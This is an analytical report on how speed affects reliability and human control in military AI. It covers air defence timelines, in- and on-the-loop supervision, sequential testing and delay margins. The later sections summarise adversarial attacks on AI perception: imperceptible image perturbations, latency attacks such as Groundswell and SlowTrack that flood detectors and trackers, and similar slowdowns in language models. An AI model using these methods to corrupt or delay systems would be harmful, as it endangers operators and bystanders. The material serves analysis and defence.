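# Decision speed in military AI: reliability, delay and human control

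## How an engagement is timed, and what safety and control mean

Armed forces automated parts of air defence long before the current wave of AI, because a missile can cover the final distance to a ship faster than the crew can identify it. The Phalanx, a radar-guided gun first installed on a warship in 1980, automatically performs search, detection, tracking, firing and kill assessment, according to the U.S. Navy's *MK 15* (2021). Newer systems extend automation from single guns to whole command networks, and some use machine learning to sort sensor data or propose targets. They reduce latency, the time between a system receiving an input and responding to it. Whether and how shorter latency makes weapons more dangerous is disputed.

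Part of the dispute is about how reliable the AI is. In the *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), the head of the AI company Anthropic wrote that today's most advanced AI systems are "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons", though he granted that such weapons may one day prove critical to national defence. Seven weeks earlier, Pete Hegseth, the US Secretary of War, had put speed first, writing in the AI strategy of the Department of War (as the US Department of Defense is now also called) that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (2026). Alignment is roughly the match between what an AI system does and what people want from it.

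The two men were partly talking about different kinds of speed. Hegseth mostly meant the pace of fielding, and he wanted new commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release. A missile defence that reacts in two seconds does so whether the navy took ten years or ten weeks to install it. Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* records that Hegseth counts test and evaluation among the barriers to remove. A weapon fielded without those tests may react just as quickly, but nobody would know its error rate. A critic in Inkstick's *The Pentagon’s AI Surge Is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy* objects that the strategy measures success by adoption rate and ignores reliability. That is a little too strong, since Hegseth also asked for measures of "mission impact", but adoption does come first in the memo.

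### The stages of an engagement

An engagement is the sequence from detecting a target to firing on it. The US Air Force calls its version the "kill chain" and divides it into find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. A slightly different list is clearer for a ship under missile attack: detect, track, identify, decide, fire and assess.

Geometry limits how early a radar can detect a missile, however fast the computers are. Radar works along a line of sight, so a missile that skims the waves stays hidden until it crosses the horizon. Boord and Hoffman point out in *Missile Defense Problem* that a navy must raise a radar to four times its height to double the distance to the horizon. Attackers delay detection further by jamming radar and by using shapes that scatter its energy.

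A system needs several radar detections to confirm a target and work out its course and speed, but a rotating radar looks in any given direction only once every few seconds. *Integrated Ship Defense* (Prengaman, Wetzlar and Bailey, 2001) describes how the US Navy's Ship Self-Defense System gives each track a quality score based on how rarely the sensor produces false tracks of that kind, then raises the score with each further detection and lowers it with each miss. When a track is important but its score is too low, the system passes it to a fire-control radar, which updates much faster.

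Identification means sorting hostile aircraft from friendly and neutral ones, using clues such as speed, flight path, transponder replies and radio emissions. *An Introduction to SSDS Concepts and Development* (Whitely, 2001) gives a fictional example from a Navy planning document. An aircraft leaves the commercial traffic pattern, and its label changes from "assumed friendly" to "assumed hostile". When two missiles separate from it, it is positively identified as hostile.

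The decision to fire comes next. Prengaman and colleagues put a typical manual decision at 15 seconds. The interceptor then flies to the target, which takes most of the time at long range. In one of Boord and Hoffman's worked examples, a defender detects a missile 56 km away and takes 10 seconds to react. The missile and the interceptor both fly at the speed of sound, and they meet 26 km from the defender after the interceptor has flown for 76 seconds. If the missile flies at three times the speed of sound, the same interceptor meets it only about 11 km out. Finally, the defender assesses whether the shot worked and whether there is time for another.

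So the human decision is only one of several places to save time. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Compressing the Kill Chain* says the Air Force can cut time from every stage and from the "seams" between them, where one system or team hands over to the next. Five seconds saved in tracking can shorten the engagement or give the officer more time to decide.

### The decision window

The decision window is the time left for identifying a target and deciding, after subtracting the time needed to detect it and the time the weapon needs to reach it. Take an illustrative case, with round figures invented for the purpose. A ship has a usable detection of a missile at 24 km. It must meet the missile no closer than 6 km, and its interceptor takes 10 seconds to get there. The missile therefore has 18 km to cover, and

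decision window = 18,000 m ÷ missile speed − 10 s.

| Missile speed | Time to cover 18 km | Decision window | Room for a 15-second manual decision? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 m/s | 60 s | 50 s | Yes |
| 600 m/s | 30 s | 20 s | Barely |
| 900 m/s | 20 s | 10 s | No |

When the missile's speed triples, the window shrinks to a fifth because the interceptor still needs 10 seconds. A crew that needs 15 seconds runs out of time at a missile speed of 720 m/s. Automation could solve this, and so could earlier warning. A ship that detected the 900 m/s missile at 60 km, for example through an aircraft's radar, would again have 50 seconds.

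The real figures are, if anything, worse. Prengaman and colleagues consider a supersonic sea-skimming missile that appears at a horizon of about 10 nautical miles, covers half a nautical mile each second and hits the ship 20 seconds later. A 15-second manual decision leaves 5 seconds for all the other stages, and they conclude that a crew approving each shot by hand cannot defend against such a missile.

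A rocket-propelled grenade fired at a vehicle from 60 m away would arrive in 0.2 seconds at 300 m/s, the speed of the slowest missile in the table. Nobody can recognise it and approve a response in that time. Some armoured vehicles carry active protection systems, which detect such a projectile and try to destroy it before it hits. *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017), a survey by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), lists them with air defence systems among existing semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons. The crew still makes a decision, but they make it when they switch the system on, perhaps hours before anyone fires at them.

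### The observe-orient-decide-act cycle

Military writers often discuss speed using a model that the US Air Force colonel John Boyd developed from his thinking about air combat. A combatant observes what is happening, orients (fits the observations into a picture of the situation), decides and acts, and the action changes what there is to observe. If one side completes the cycle faster, the other keeps responding to a situation that no longer exists. Armed forces therefore want a shorter cycle even when they face no incoming fire. Rupert Jones, a retired British major general, told a panel covered in Computer Weekly's *Military AI caught in tension between speed and control* that "you're racing your adversary to make better, quicker decisions", and that an opponent who decides faster will probably gain momentum even with imperfect decisions.

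A deadline is the latest moment when a result is still useful. Physics sets the missile's deadline, but in Boyd's contest the deadline depends on the opponent's speed, so each side's gain shortens the other's time. The argument about an arms race in speed starts from this effect. Many targets impose no tight deadline. A headquarters building, for example, will be in the same place in an hour. Mobile targets fall in between. Serb tanks hid under trees during the Kosovo campaign, and the Air Force wanted a shorter kill chain so that it could strike such targets during the brief periods when they were exposed. An argument that speed is necessary against a sea-skimming missile may have little force for a headquarters building, and defenders of fast systems do not always say which case they mean.

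### Supervision, control and safety

A system with a person in the loop fires only after that person approves the engagement, while a system with a person on the loop proceeds unless the person stops it. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) gives the US versions of these terms and adds a third, out of the loop, for weapons that select and engage targets with no further human intervention. Under the US definitions, a "fire and forget" missile counts as in the loop because a person chose its target, even though that person may have no further part in its flight. Having a person in the loop therefore does not guarantee that anyone can call off an engagement after approving it.

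On-the-loop supervision has a weakness too, because a veto also takes time. The supervisor has to notice the engagement, work out what the system is about to hit and press the button. Someone who needs 15 seconds to approve a shot might manage to veto one within the 10-second window above, but only by deciding with less information about the target.

The labels can also stop matching how people supervise a system. Hill and Gerras, professors at the US Army War College, argue that human approval becomes a bottleneck when machines generate decisions faster than people can consider them, and that people under this pressure improvise. They may, for example, bundle many recommendations into one approval. An officer who signs off a list of forty targets has approved each of them on paper, but in Hill and Gerras's view this has become on-the-loop supervision, even though it is still called in-the-loop.

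People can also exercise control before an engagement starts. Officers using the Ship Self-Defense System enter rules for each sector around the ship. In Prengaman and colleagues' example, the gun and missiles fire automatically at radar tracks moving at 500 knots or more, while the decoys need an operator's consent. The officers also choose a "Normal" or "Sensitive" response for each weapon. "Sensitive" lets the system fire on weaker evidence, which gains time but slightly raises the chance of error. This is real control, but it applies to a sector and a watch, and gives people little say over any single shot. According to *Increasing Complexity* (2023), by the Dutch peace organisation PAX, every autonomous weapon has such a period after deployment in which it can apply force without direct human approval. How much control the earlier decision gives depends on how long that period lasts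 and what might enter the sector during it. PAX adds that early systems of this type, such as Phalanx, which mainly shoot at projectiles, raised far fewer legal and ethical concerns than later ones.

Human control is the ability of responsible people to direct, limit and stop a system's use of force. In engineering, by contrast, feedback control means that a system measures its own error and corrects it in time to stay stable, as a thermostat or an autopilot does. A weapon can have excellent feedback control with no human control. Australian military doctrine, quoted in *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026), distinguishes command, which includes responsibility and accountability, from control, which concerns carrying out orders. Hepworth and colleagues think the popular phrase "meaningful human control" implies a person micro-managing the machine, and they prefer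 "command". The UN expert group on autonomous weapons has moved to "context-appropriate human judgement and control".

A system has a safety problem when it does the wrong thing, and a control problem when nobody can direct or stop it. Two invented cases show that one problem can occur without the other.

An air defence crew has a 50-second window. A faulty database leads the software to label a friendly aircraft as hostile. The officer has time to look, a working abort switch and full authority. He or she finds nothing that contradicts the label and approves the shot. This is a false engagement, meaning that the system fired on something it should not have hit, even though human control was intact throughout.

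Suppose a fire on a warship burns through the cable between an automatic gun and its console. For the next minute, the gun fires only at incoming missiles and destroys them. It makes no mistakes, but nobody aboard could have stopped it from firing. If a rescue helicopter had approached, its crew's only protection would have been the gun's ability to tell a helicopter from a missile.

In *Michael C. Horowitz on When Speed Kills*, the political scientist Michael Horowitz similarly treats greater operational speed and reduced human control as separate characteristics of autonomous weapons, each with its own consequences for deterrence and escalation.

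Safety also involves several distinct properties. Reliability is how often a system does the right thing in the conditions its designers built it for. Robustness is how well it keeps doing so in unfamiliar conditions or when an opponent interferes. Security is the narrower task of keeping an opponent away from the system's software, data and communications. A weapon can do well on one and badly on another. During sea trials of the Ship Self-Defense System, a layer of air near the surface trapped the radar beam and carried back echoes from objects several hundred miles away, which appeared to be close to the ship. No enemy was involved, but a system that was reliable in ordinary air might have fired at these false targets. The Ship Self-Defense System coped by relying on measurements of how fast the objects were moving.

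An opponent can attack either a system's answer or its timing. An integrity attack makes the system give a wrong answer. Boord and Hoffman describe jammers that record a radar pulse and send it back after a delay, so that the radar shows missiles that are not there. A latency attack makes the system answer late, even if the answer is correct. Plain noise jamming can do this, because a radar takes longer to detect a missile when it has to pick the echo out of noise. In a 10-second engagement window, a delay of a few seconds may help the attacker as much as a false picture.

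A system that rarely reacts to false tracks may still fire on a friendly aircraft. Prengaman and colleagues report that the Navy's engineers accept one false alert to operators every 24 hours but set much stricter limits on automatic firing. They allow false automatic missile launches only a tenth as often as false automatic gunfire, though the actual rates are classified. The method behind these limits estimates whether a track is real, and a friendly airliner is a real track. Prengaman and colleagues treat the danger of firing on one as a separate and very serious problem that depends on automatic identification.

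### Two claims and a counterclaim

Critics of fast military AI argue that speed without reliability is dangerous. Hardly anyone denies this in general. Prengaman and colleagues, engineers who automated ship defence, state it as plainly as Amodei does. They write that a quick automatic response carries the risk of a wrong one, with little or no time to intervene. It is still unclear how large the danger is, and whether speed adds to it or merely accompanies immature technology.

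The other claim, that cutting latency always reduces human control, is too strong. If engineers speed up tracking or data transfer without shortening the officer's time to decide, latency falls and control may even grow. Elke Schwarz, a political theorist at Queen Mary University of London, comes close to making the claim in Computer Weekly's account of the panel. Schwarz argues that the whole purpose of these systems is to take people further out of the loop, and that people trust a machine's decision more readily when they have less time to overrule it. Some of the people furthest from Schwarz on policy accept much the same premise. Keith Dear of Fujitsu told the panel that insisting on someone in the loop as warfare speeds up is "a choice to lose", and Hill and Gerras think lethal systems without human intervention are probably inevitable. They disagree with Schwarz more about what to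 do than about how speed affects control.

Delay also causes deaths, which counts against both claims. A missed engagement, meaning a failure to fire in time at something that should be hit, can sink a ship. Whitely traces the Navy's push for faster reaction to the missile attacks on the Israeli destroyer *Elath*, HMS *Sheffield* in 1982 and USS *Stark* in 1987, all with great loss of life. The *Stark* was not at war when it was hit. Whitely worked with the laboratory that helped design the automated system, so one would expect him to stress the danger of delay, but the arithmetic supports him. Losing seconds early in an engagement leaves time for fewer shots. If each shot has an 80% chance of stopping a missile and the shots are independent, one missile in five gets past one shot, one in 25 gets past two and one in 125 gets past three.

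In SecurityWeek's *Pentagon’s Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic*, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, imagines having 90 seconds to respond to a Chinese hypersonic missile. He also asks who could object to a laser that shoots down drones by itself while soldiers sleep. According to his Senate testimony of 19 May 2026, reported in The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War*, the 90 seconds run from launch until the missile separates into decoys and multiple munitions. The time available for a decision is therefore 90 seconds minus the time sensors take to detect the launch and the time an interceptor takes to reach the missile. If those two hypothetically took 70 seconds, a person would have 20 seconds to decide. Michael's case for leaving the person out also depends on where the shot happens. He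 calls an automatic shot low-risk because it happens in space, against an object that is coming at you. The same reasoning would not cover a stretch of coast with airliners overhead.

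## What theory says about speed, error and delay

A coastal missile battery has to tell missiles from airliners, and it can usually make fewer mistakes by watching each track for longer. Statisticians can calculate fairly exactly how much the extra seconds reduce errors. Their method goes back to *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (Wald, 1945), which deals with observations that arrive one at a time. After each one, the observer either decides or waits for another.

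### Watching until the evidence is strong enough

Pabbaraju, Valiant and Verma (2025), in *A Simple Geometric Proof of the Optimality of the Sequential Probability Ratio*, explain the method with a biased coin. The coin lands on one side 75% of the time, and the task is to work out which side. The best strategy is to toss until one side leads by a set number, then name that side. With a required lead of 4, the answer is wrong once in 82 times, after about 8 tosses on average. A lead of 6 reduces the error rate to one in 730 but takes about 12 tosses, and a lead of 8 reduces it to about one in 6,560 but takes about 16. Pabbaraju and colleagues prove that any strategy with a lower error rate than one of these must use more tosses on average.

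A system watching a radar track can do much the same. After each look, it divides the probability of getting that reading from a hostile aircraft by the probability of getting it from a harmless one. It adds the logarithm of that ratio to a running score and stops when the score crosses an upper threshold (hostile) or a lower one (harmless). The track-quality score in the Ship Self-Defense System uses a similar idea, but it only tests whether a track is real.

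The waiting time depends on D, the average amount by which one look moves the score toward the right answer. Teng and Ertin (2015), in *Wald-Kernel*, give Wald's approximation for the expected number of looks. If both kinds of mistake are equally common and a is the error rate, it simplifies to

expected looks ≈ (1 − 2a) × ln((1 − a) ÷ a) ÷ D.

With D = 0.5, slightly less than one toss of the coin above provides, the figures are as follows.

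| Error rate | Expected looks | Time at one look every 2 s | Time at 10 looks per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 | 18 s | 0.9 s |
| 0.1% | 14 | 28 s | 1.4 s |
| 0.01% | 18 | 37 s | 1.8 s |

Each tenfold cut in the error rate takes four to five more looks, however low the rate already is. The trade-off between speed and reliability is therefore fairly mild: cutting errors from 1% to 0.01% only doubles the time. *Instance-dependent sequential limits as an exact information ledger* (Balsubramani, 2026) gives the same logarithm, divided by the information per look, as the approximate minimum number of looks for sequential tests in general. The last two columns also show that a faster sensor can make a system more reliable. On average, the slow radar cannot reach even a 1% error rate within 10 seconds, while the fast one reaches 0.01% in about two seconds.

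These figures are averages, but a ship has to decide by a deadline. With the coin and a required lead of 4, about one run in twenty is still undecided after 16 tosses, twice the average number. A defence system that reaches its deadline undecided has to fire or hold fire on a weak score, so its real error rate is higher than the table implies. The figures also assume that the score stops exactly at the threshold, which is a smaller inaccuracy. The last look usually carries the score somewhat past the threshold, so the test takes a little longer and errs a little less often than calculated.

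### Evidence that misleads repeatedly

The formula also assumes that each look is an independent draw from a known distribution. This is reasonable for random noise in a radar receiver but wrong for a faulty database entry, which gives the same wrong answer on every look. If such faults affect one aircraft in 500, going from 9 looks to 14 cuts the total error rate from about 1.2% to 0.3%. Going to 18 looks cuts it to 0.21%, and further looks cannot bring it below 0.2%.

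Software that learns from examples has to estimate how much each reading should count, and Teng and Ertin note that errors in those estimates accumulate with each observation. If a classifier was never trained on a certain type of aircraft and slightly misreads it each time, longer observation makes the classifier more confident in the wrong label.

An opponent can produce this effect on purpose. In the coin example, an opponent could tamper with the coin that favours tails so that it lands heads 60% of the time. An observer who does not know this and still tosses until one side leads by 4 would be wrong 84% of the time. A more cautious observer who waits for a lead of 8 would be wrong 96% of the time.

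Waiting can still work if the designer anticipates the tampering. *Sequential Adversarial Hypothesis Testing* (Modak, Bakshi and colleagues, 2025) analyzes an opponent who sees all past observations and then chooses, within limits, the distribution of the next one, so the observations are no longer independent. A modified Wald's test still drives errors down exponentially, but at a rate set by the two most similar distributions the opponent can produce. In the coin example, the test must now separate 75% heads from 60% heads. Each toss gives about a tenth as much information as before, so reaching a 1% error rate takes 80 or 90 tosses instead of about 8.

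Their result requires that the two sets of distributions do not overlap. If an attacker can make a missile match an airliner's height, speed, route and transponder code, then D is zero for all of those readings, and the observer learns no more from 900 looks than from nine. *Asymptotic Nash Equilibrium for the M-ary Sequential Adversarial Hypothesis Testing Game* (2022) makes the same condition explicit by limiting how far the opponent can distort the data, which ensures that the observer can learn the truth. Whether real opponents stay within such limits is a question for experiments on machine perception. The practical advice is to measure something the attacker cannot easily fake. If no such measurement is available, waiting uses up the time left to act without adding useful information.

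The same tampering can delay an answer (a latency attack) or make it wrong (an integrity attack), depending on the stopping rule. A well-designed test that runs until it reaches its threshold still gives the correct answer, but late. If the deadline forces an answer after 9 looks, the lost information causes errors instead.

### Delay inside a feedback loop

Longer observation has mostly helped in the cases so far, but delay has no such benefit in feedback control. A gun mount, for example, follows a target by measuring its pointing error and turning to reduce it. If the measurement is old, the mount corrects an error that has since changed. With enough delay, the error has already reversed when the correction arrives, so the correction pushes the barrel further off target and the barrel's swings grow.

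Two numbers determine how much delay a loop can take. The crossover frequency, measured in radians per second, is the frequency at which the loop's overall gain falls to one. It is a rough measure of how fast the loop responds. The phase margin is the extra lag, expressed as an angle, that would make the loop unstable at that frequency. A delay adds lag equal to the frequency times the delay, so the lecture notes *Delay and delay margin* arrive at

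tolerated extra delay = phase margin ÷ crossover frequency.

With a phase margin of 60 degrees (1.05 radians), a feedback loop tolerates 105 milliseconds of extra delay at a crossover frequency of 10 radians per second, and 52 milliseconds at 20 radians per second. Lower latency helps feedback control, but a loop tuned to respond faster tolerates less of any delay that remains. An attacker who added 60 milliseconds of delay would destabilise the faster loop but not the slower one.

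Tuning usually changes both the crossover frequency and the phase margin. In a worked example in the notes, raising the gain tenfold increases the crossover frequency from 0.5 to 5 radians per second and reduces the phase margin from 100 to 85 degrees. The tolerated delay drops from 3.49 seconds to 0.296 seconds. The textbook *Adaptive Control* (2024) adds that a loop can have several crossover frequencies, in which case the delay margin is the smallest of the resulting delays. It recommends a delay margin of at least one sampling period, which is roughly enough to keep the loop stable if a measurement arrives one cycle late.

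Better tuning cannot always compensate for delay in a control loop. *On the Achievable Delay Margin Using LTI Control for Unstable Plants* (Middleton and Miller, 2007) proves that if a process's error grows exponentially without control, there is a limit to the delay that any linear controller with fixed settings can tolerate. Controllers whose settings vary over time can exceed this limit, at least in theory. If the uncontrolled error doubles every second, the simplest controller, which corrects in proportion to the latest measured error, fails when the delay exceeds about 1.4 seconds, whatever its gain.

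A person who takes half a second to react cannot steer a gun mount whose control loop tolerates only 52 milliseconds of delay. This matters little for human control, because the crew only needs to decide what the gun may shoot at and to be able to stop it. If a system starts one engagement every 2 seconds and a supervisor takes 10 seconds to notice a fault and halt it, about 5 engagements go ahead in the meantime. At two engagements per second, about 20 do. The supervisor reacts equally fast in both cases, but stopping the faster system prevents less of the harm.

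### Fast layers and slow layers

If people are too slow for the inner loop and machines are unreliable judges of what to shoot at, an obvious design is to give each the part it does well. Some of the theory for this comes from neuroscience. Nakahira, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Fitts' Law for speed-accuracy trade-off describes a diversity-enabled sweet spot*, model a person reaching for a target. In the worst case, reaching takes at least

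T + F ÷ R,

where T is the delay around the loop, F is the number of bits needed to single out the target and R is the number of bits the nerves carry per second. Nerves cannot be good at both. In the model, a bundle with a given cost carries information at a rate proportional to its delay, so a quicker bundle carries fewer bits.

Invented figures illustrate the trade-off. Reaching for a target whose width is one-eighth of its distance from the hand requires 4 bits. If a nerve bundle has a delay of 0.2 seconds and carries 20 bits per second, the reach takes 0.4 seconds. If the delay falls to 0.05 seconds, the rate drops to 5 bits per second and the reach takes 0.85 seconds, even though the signals arrive sooner. With a delay of 0.8 seconds, the rate rises to 80 bits per second, but the reach also takes 0.85 seconds because the delay takes up nearly all of that time.

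Nakahira and colleagues tested the formula by having people move a cursor to a target with a steering wheel. When they added delay or coarser steps between the wheel and the cursor, the time people took to reach the target changed as the formula predicts. They also found that people who could use both a fast and a slow cursor speed generally reached the target sooner than people who had only one of them. Those with both speeds typically started fast and then slowed down for accuracy.

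A companion paper, *Diversity-enabled sweet spots in layered architectures* (2019), argues that layered control makes the nervous system both fast and accurate, even though its components must trade speed against accuracy. In the eye, for example, a fast but inaccurate reflex stabilises the image when the head moves, while a slower, more accurate system follows moving objects.

Steering a cursor, the task in these studies, is very different from commanding an air defence battery. The bigger obstacle to applying the results is that some military errors cannot be corrected. In the studies, the slow layer corrects the fast layer's errors, such as a cursor overshooting its target, but nobody can undo an interceptor's hit on an airliner. The layered model supports giving machines the fast steps that a crew can reverse, such as turning a radar toward a track or swinging a launcher round. It gives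 much weaker support for firing automatically and having a human review the shot afterwards.

### One window for machine and human

The time available for human review depends on the length of the decision window as well as the machine's speed. Suppose that the software identifies a track and recommends an action, and an officer then reviews the recommendation. Both steps have to fit into one decision window of 10 seconds.

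| Arrangement | Machine time | Fires at | Human review time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow software | 6 s | 10 s | 4 s |
| Fast software, same firing time | 1 s | 10 s | 9 s |
| Fast software, whole saving spent on firing sooner | 1 s | 5 s | 4 s |
| Fast software, firing sooner still | 1 s | 3 s | 2 s |

Cutting machine time from 6 seconds to 1 more than doubles the officer's review time if nothing else changes. But a commander may have good reason to fire at 5 seconds, since an earlier first shot may leave time for a second shot. The officer then has 4 seconds, the same as before. Review time falls below 4 seconds only in the last row, where the commander shortens the sequence by more than the software saved. If faster enemy missiles shrink the window from 10 seconds to 5, the officer again has the original 4 seconds, even with the faster software.

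The number of targets matters as much as the firing time. If officers review targets one by one,

review time per target = officers × (firing time − machine time) ÷ targets.

With the fast software and the full 10 seconds, one officer has 9 seconds for a single target but only 3 seconds each for three, less than the slow software allowed for one. The same division applies when no missile is in the air. An officer on an eight-hour shift can give 20 proposed targets 24 minutes each. If software proposes 200, each gets under two and a half minutes, even if all of them are buildings that will still be there next week. Unless the headquarters hires more officers or leaves most of the list for later, producing targets faster reduces human control even when no physical event sets a deadline.

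The table assumes that the fast software is as accurate as the slow software. That is plausible if the five seconds were saved by a better processor or a quicker data link, but false if they were saved by watching the track for less time. At three looks per second and D = 0.5, 6 seconds allow 18 looks and an error rate of about 0.01%. One second allows three looks, and the error rate rises to roughly 12% (the approximation is crude for so few looks). The officer has 9 seconds either way, but if the software watched the track for less time, the officer spends much of those 9 seconds catching mistakes that the slow software would have avoided. Anyone assessing a claim about a faster weapon should therefore ask how the time was saved.

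### When waiting pays

Whether to use the available time depends on the cost of each kind of mistake and on how common real threats are. When threats are rare, most of the tracks a test labels hostile can be harmless, even if its error rate is only 1%. Suppose one unidentified track in 1,000 is a missile. Out of 100,000 tracks, a test with a 1% error rate correctly flags 99 of the 100 missiles and wrongly flags 999 harmless aircraft. At an error rate of 0.01%, the false flags fall to about 10. Near a busy air route, going from 9 looks to 18 therefore turns a system whose alarms are usually wrong into one whose alarms are usually right. In open war, with few civilian aircraft about, 9 looks might be enough.

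The standard way to strike the balance, which Pabbaraju and colleagues set out in general form, is to put a price on each kind of error and a price on each look, then minimise the total. Near the optimum, each extra look removes roughly a share D of the remaining errors. Another look is therefore worth taking as long as

D × error rate × cost of an error > cost of a look.

If each look does 0.1% as much harm as an error and D is 0.5, the system should stop when its error rate reaches 0.2%. If an opponent degrades the evidence so that D falls to 0.05, the system should watch for longer and still accept ten times as many errors, stopping at about 2%.

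In missile defence, the price of waiting comes in jumps, because a few seconds may cost nothing until they cost a shot. Suppose that a ship can fire now and have time for two shots, or wait for a human review and have time for only one. If each shot again has an 80% chance of success, a missile gets through 4% of the time against two shots and 20% against one. Let p be the probability that the track is hostile, M the cost of a missile hitting the ship, F the cost of a false engagement, and r the share of harmless tracks that the review catches. The expected losses are

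fire now: 0.04 × p × M + (1 − p) × F

wait: 0.20 × p × M + (1 − r) × (1 − p) × F.

Waiting reduces expected harm when r × (1 − p) × F is greater than 0.16 × p × M. The left side is the harm from false engagements that the review prevents, and the right side is the harm from missiles that the second shot would have stopped. The ship should wait if the probability that the track is hostile is below the threshold in the table.

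| Harmless tracks caught by review | False engagement as costly as a hit on the ship | False engagement three times as costly |
|---|---|---|
| All | 86% | 95% |
| Half | 76% | 90% |
| One in ten | 38% | 65% |
| None | Never wait | Never wait |

So a perfect reviewer is worth waiting for even when the track is probably a missile, but a reviewer who almost always agrees with the machine is worth far less. Reviewers can also wrongly clear a real missile. If they do this for one real missile in twenty, the 0.16 in the formula becomes 0.20, and the first figure in the table falls from 86% to 83%.

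These few symbols capture much of the disagreement between defenders and critics of fast weapons. For Michael's hypersonic missile in space, p is close to 1 and a false shot has little to hit, so waiting is hardly ever worthwhile. Over a coast with airliners, p may be low and F enormous. The ratio of F to M is the hardest value to agree on, partly because a missed engagement kills a ship's crew, while a false one may kill passengers who have no part in the conflict.

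### When speed costs human control

Lower latency does not always reduce human control, because a commander can give the officer the time saved. People lose control over individual engagements when a system brings firing forward by more than the time it saves, or handles more targets, without a matching increase in the number or speed of supervisors. The same constraint applies to the supervisor who needs 10 seconds to halt a system. Schwarz's argument that armed forces build these systems to take people out of the loop is therefore a prediction about how they will use the time saved, which no equation can settle.

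The narrower claim rests on assumptions that, if wrong, could either strengthen or weaken it. In the model, the machine and the officer work one after the other. If the officer already studies the radar picture while the software runs, slow software takes away less review time than the table suggests, and replacing it gains less. The model also lets any officer take any target, whereas in a real command post one officer may sit idle while another has a queue. Most importantly, it treats review time as a measure of control. Nine seconds of review give more control than four only if officers use the extra five to check something, and an officer with a strong automation bias may approve the same recommendation in either case.

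## Experiments on machine perception under attack

Theory cannot settle how much of a system's evidence a real opponent can corrupt. Researchers have tested this, mostly on camera systems for self-driving cars and more recently on language models.

### Wrong answers and late answers

An integrity attack on a camera system can change an image in ways that people barely notice. *Get Rich or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025) used 200 photographs that other researchers had altered in 2023, changing each pixel's colour values by at most 16 steps out of 255. Qwen-2.5-VL-72B, a large open model that takes both images and text, correctly labelled 57% of the original photographs and 13% of the altered ones. The alterations were not tuned to this model, which did not yet exist in 2023.

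A latency attack slows a system by making it do more work. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, compares it to flooding a website with requests. A latency attack, however, needs only one input of ordinary size that triggers far more computation than usual. Filters that count requests or bytes therefore miss it, and an operator who monitors only accuracy may not notice it either.

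In several of the experiments with long delays, though, accuracy collapsed as well, so the results separate latency attacks from integrity attacks less clearly than the definitions do. The survey describes an attack called Groundswell that raised a detector's processing time from 15.2 to 41.4 milliseconds, but the detector then found only 18% of the objects it had found before. A gentler version left 64% of the detections intact and took 24 milliseconds, within the 30-millisecond limit that Groundswell's designers had set. The version that exceeded the limit therefore also produced errors that a monitor could notice.

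### How false objects multiply the work

A camera pipeline usually has a detector and a tracker. In each video frame, the detector proposes many candidate boxes around possible objects. A filter called non-maximum suppression then removes boxes that overlap a better one. In the worst case, the filter compares every box with every other box, so its work grows with the square of the number of boxes. Groundswell raised the number of candidates from 101 to about 19,000, and the number of possible pairs from about 5,000 to about 180 million. The measured time increased only by a factor of 2.7, partly because graphics processors make many comparisons at once.

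The tracker connects detections from one frame to the next. It predicts where each known object, or track, should be, compares every prediction with every new detection, and matches them up. With 20 tracks and 20 detections, that makes 400 comparisons. The tracker also keeps an object in memory for a while after the detector stops finding it, because a car that passes behind a lorry will probably reappear. As a result, false objects from one frame still take up processing time in later frames. If the detector passes on at most 500 objects per frame and the tracker keeps each for 30 frames, the memory could grow to 15,000 tracks.

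Gu and colleagues call this effect intermediate-work amplification. An attacker inflates the number of items passing between two stages, which slows the later stage. They find the same pattern in language models, where the items are words or reasoning steps. In one demonstration they cite, a crafted input raised a commercial translation service's response time from 1 millisecond to 6 seconds.

### The condition for a missed deadline

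A large slowdown in one stage may not matter. Let T be the pipeline's normal latency, D its deadline, and f the share of T that the attacked stage takes up. The attacked stage normally takes f × T, and everything else takes (1 − f) × T. If the attack makes the stage A times slower, the whole pipeline takes

(1 − f) × T + A × f × T = T × (1 + f × (A − 1)).

The pipeline misses its deadline when this is greater than D. Dividing by T and rearranging gives the condition in the survey:

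A > 1 + (D ÷ T − 1) ÷ f.

At 30 frames per second, frames arrive every 33 milliseconds, so a pipeline that normally takes 20 milliseconds has 13 to spare, or 0.65 of its normal latency. If tracking takes 2 of the normal 20 milliseconds, it must grow beyond 15 milliseconds before the pipeline runs late. A must therefore exceed 1 + 0.65 ÷ 0.1 = 7.5.

The table shows the slowdown an attacker needs in other cases, with the deadline still at 33 milliseconds.

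| Normal latency | Attacked stage takes 10% of it | Attacked stage takes 50% of it |
|---|---|---|
| 10 ms | 24 times | 5.6 times |
| 20 ms | 7.5 times | 2.3 times |
| 30 ms | 2 times | 1.2 times |

A faster pipeline is therefore harder to push past its deadline, but as with an officer's review time, this advantage depends on how the designers use the time saved. If they cut the latency from 20 to 10 milliseconds and also double the frame rate, the deadline falls to about 16.7 milliseconds. With a 10% share, the attacker then needs a slowdown of 7.7 times, almost the same as before.

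The formula assumes that the stages run one after another. If the detector starts on the next frame while the tracker is still working on the last one, a slower tracker does not slow the system until it becomes the slowest stage. The formula also leaves out other users of the same computer. Gu and colleagues describe an attack that roughly doubled the demand on a shared server. Because the server was already near capacity, the slowest 1% of other users' requests took between 2 and 13 times as long. A command network in which many sensors share one processing centre could have the same weakness. Finally, a missed deadline does harm only if the system has no safe way to handle a late result. A car, for example, can often stop by the roadside.

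### Slowing a driving system

Ma, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *SlowTrack*, were the first to aim a latency attack at the whole camera pipeline, not just the detector. They tested four trackers on three graphics cards with two sets of street video. On average, the attack slowed tracking by a factor of 453.8 and the whole pipeline by a factor of 28.4. By the formula above, this implies that tracking normally takes about 6% of the pipeline's time. The pipeline slowdown ranged from a factor of about 10 in one pipeline to about 50 in several others. In the combination the researchers considered most realistic, the attack raised latency from roughly 21 milliseconds to 1,082.

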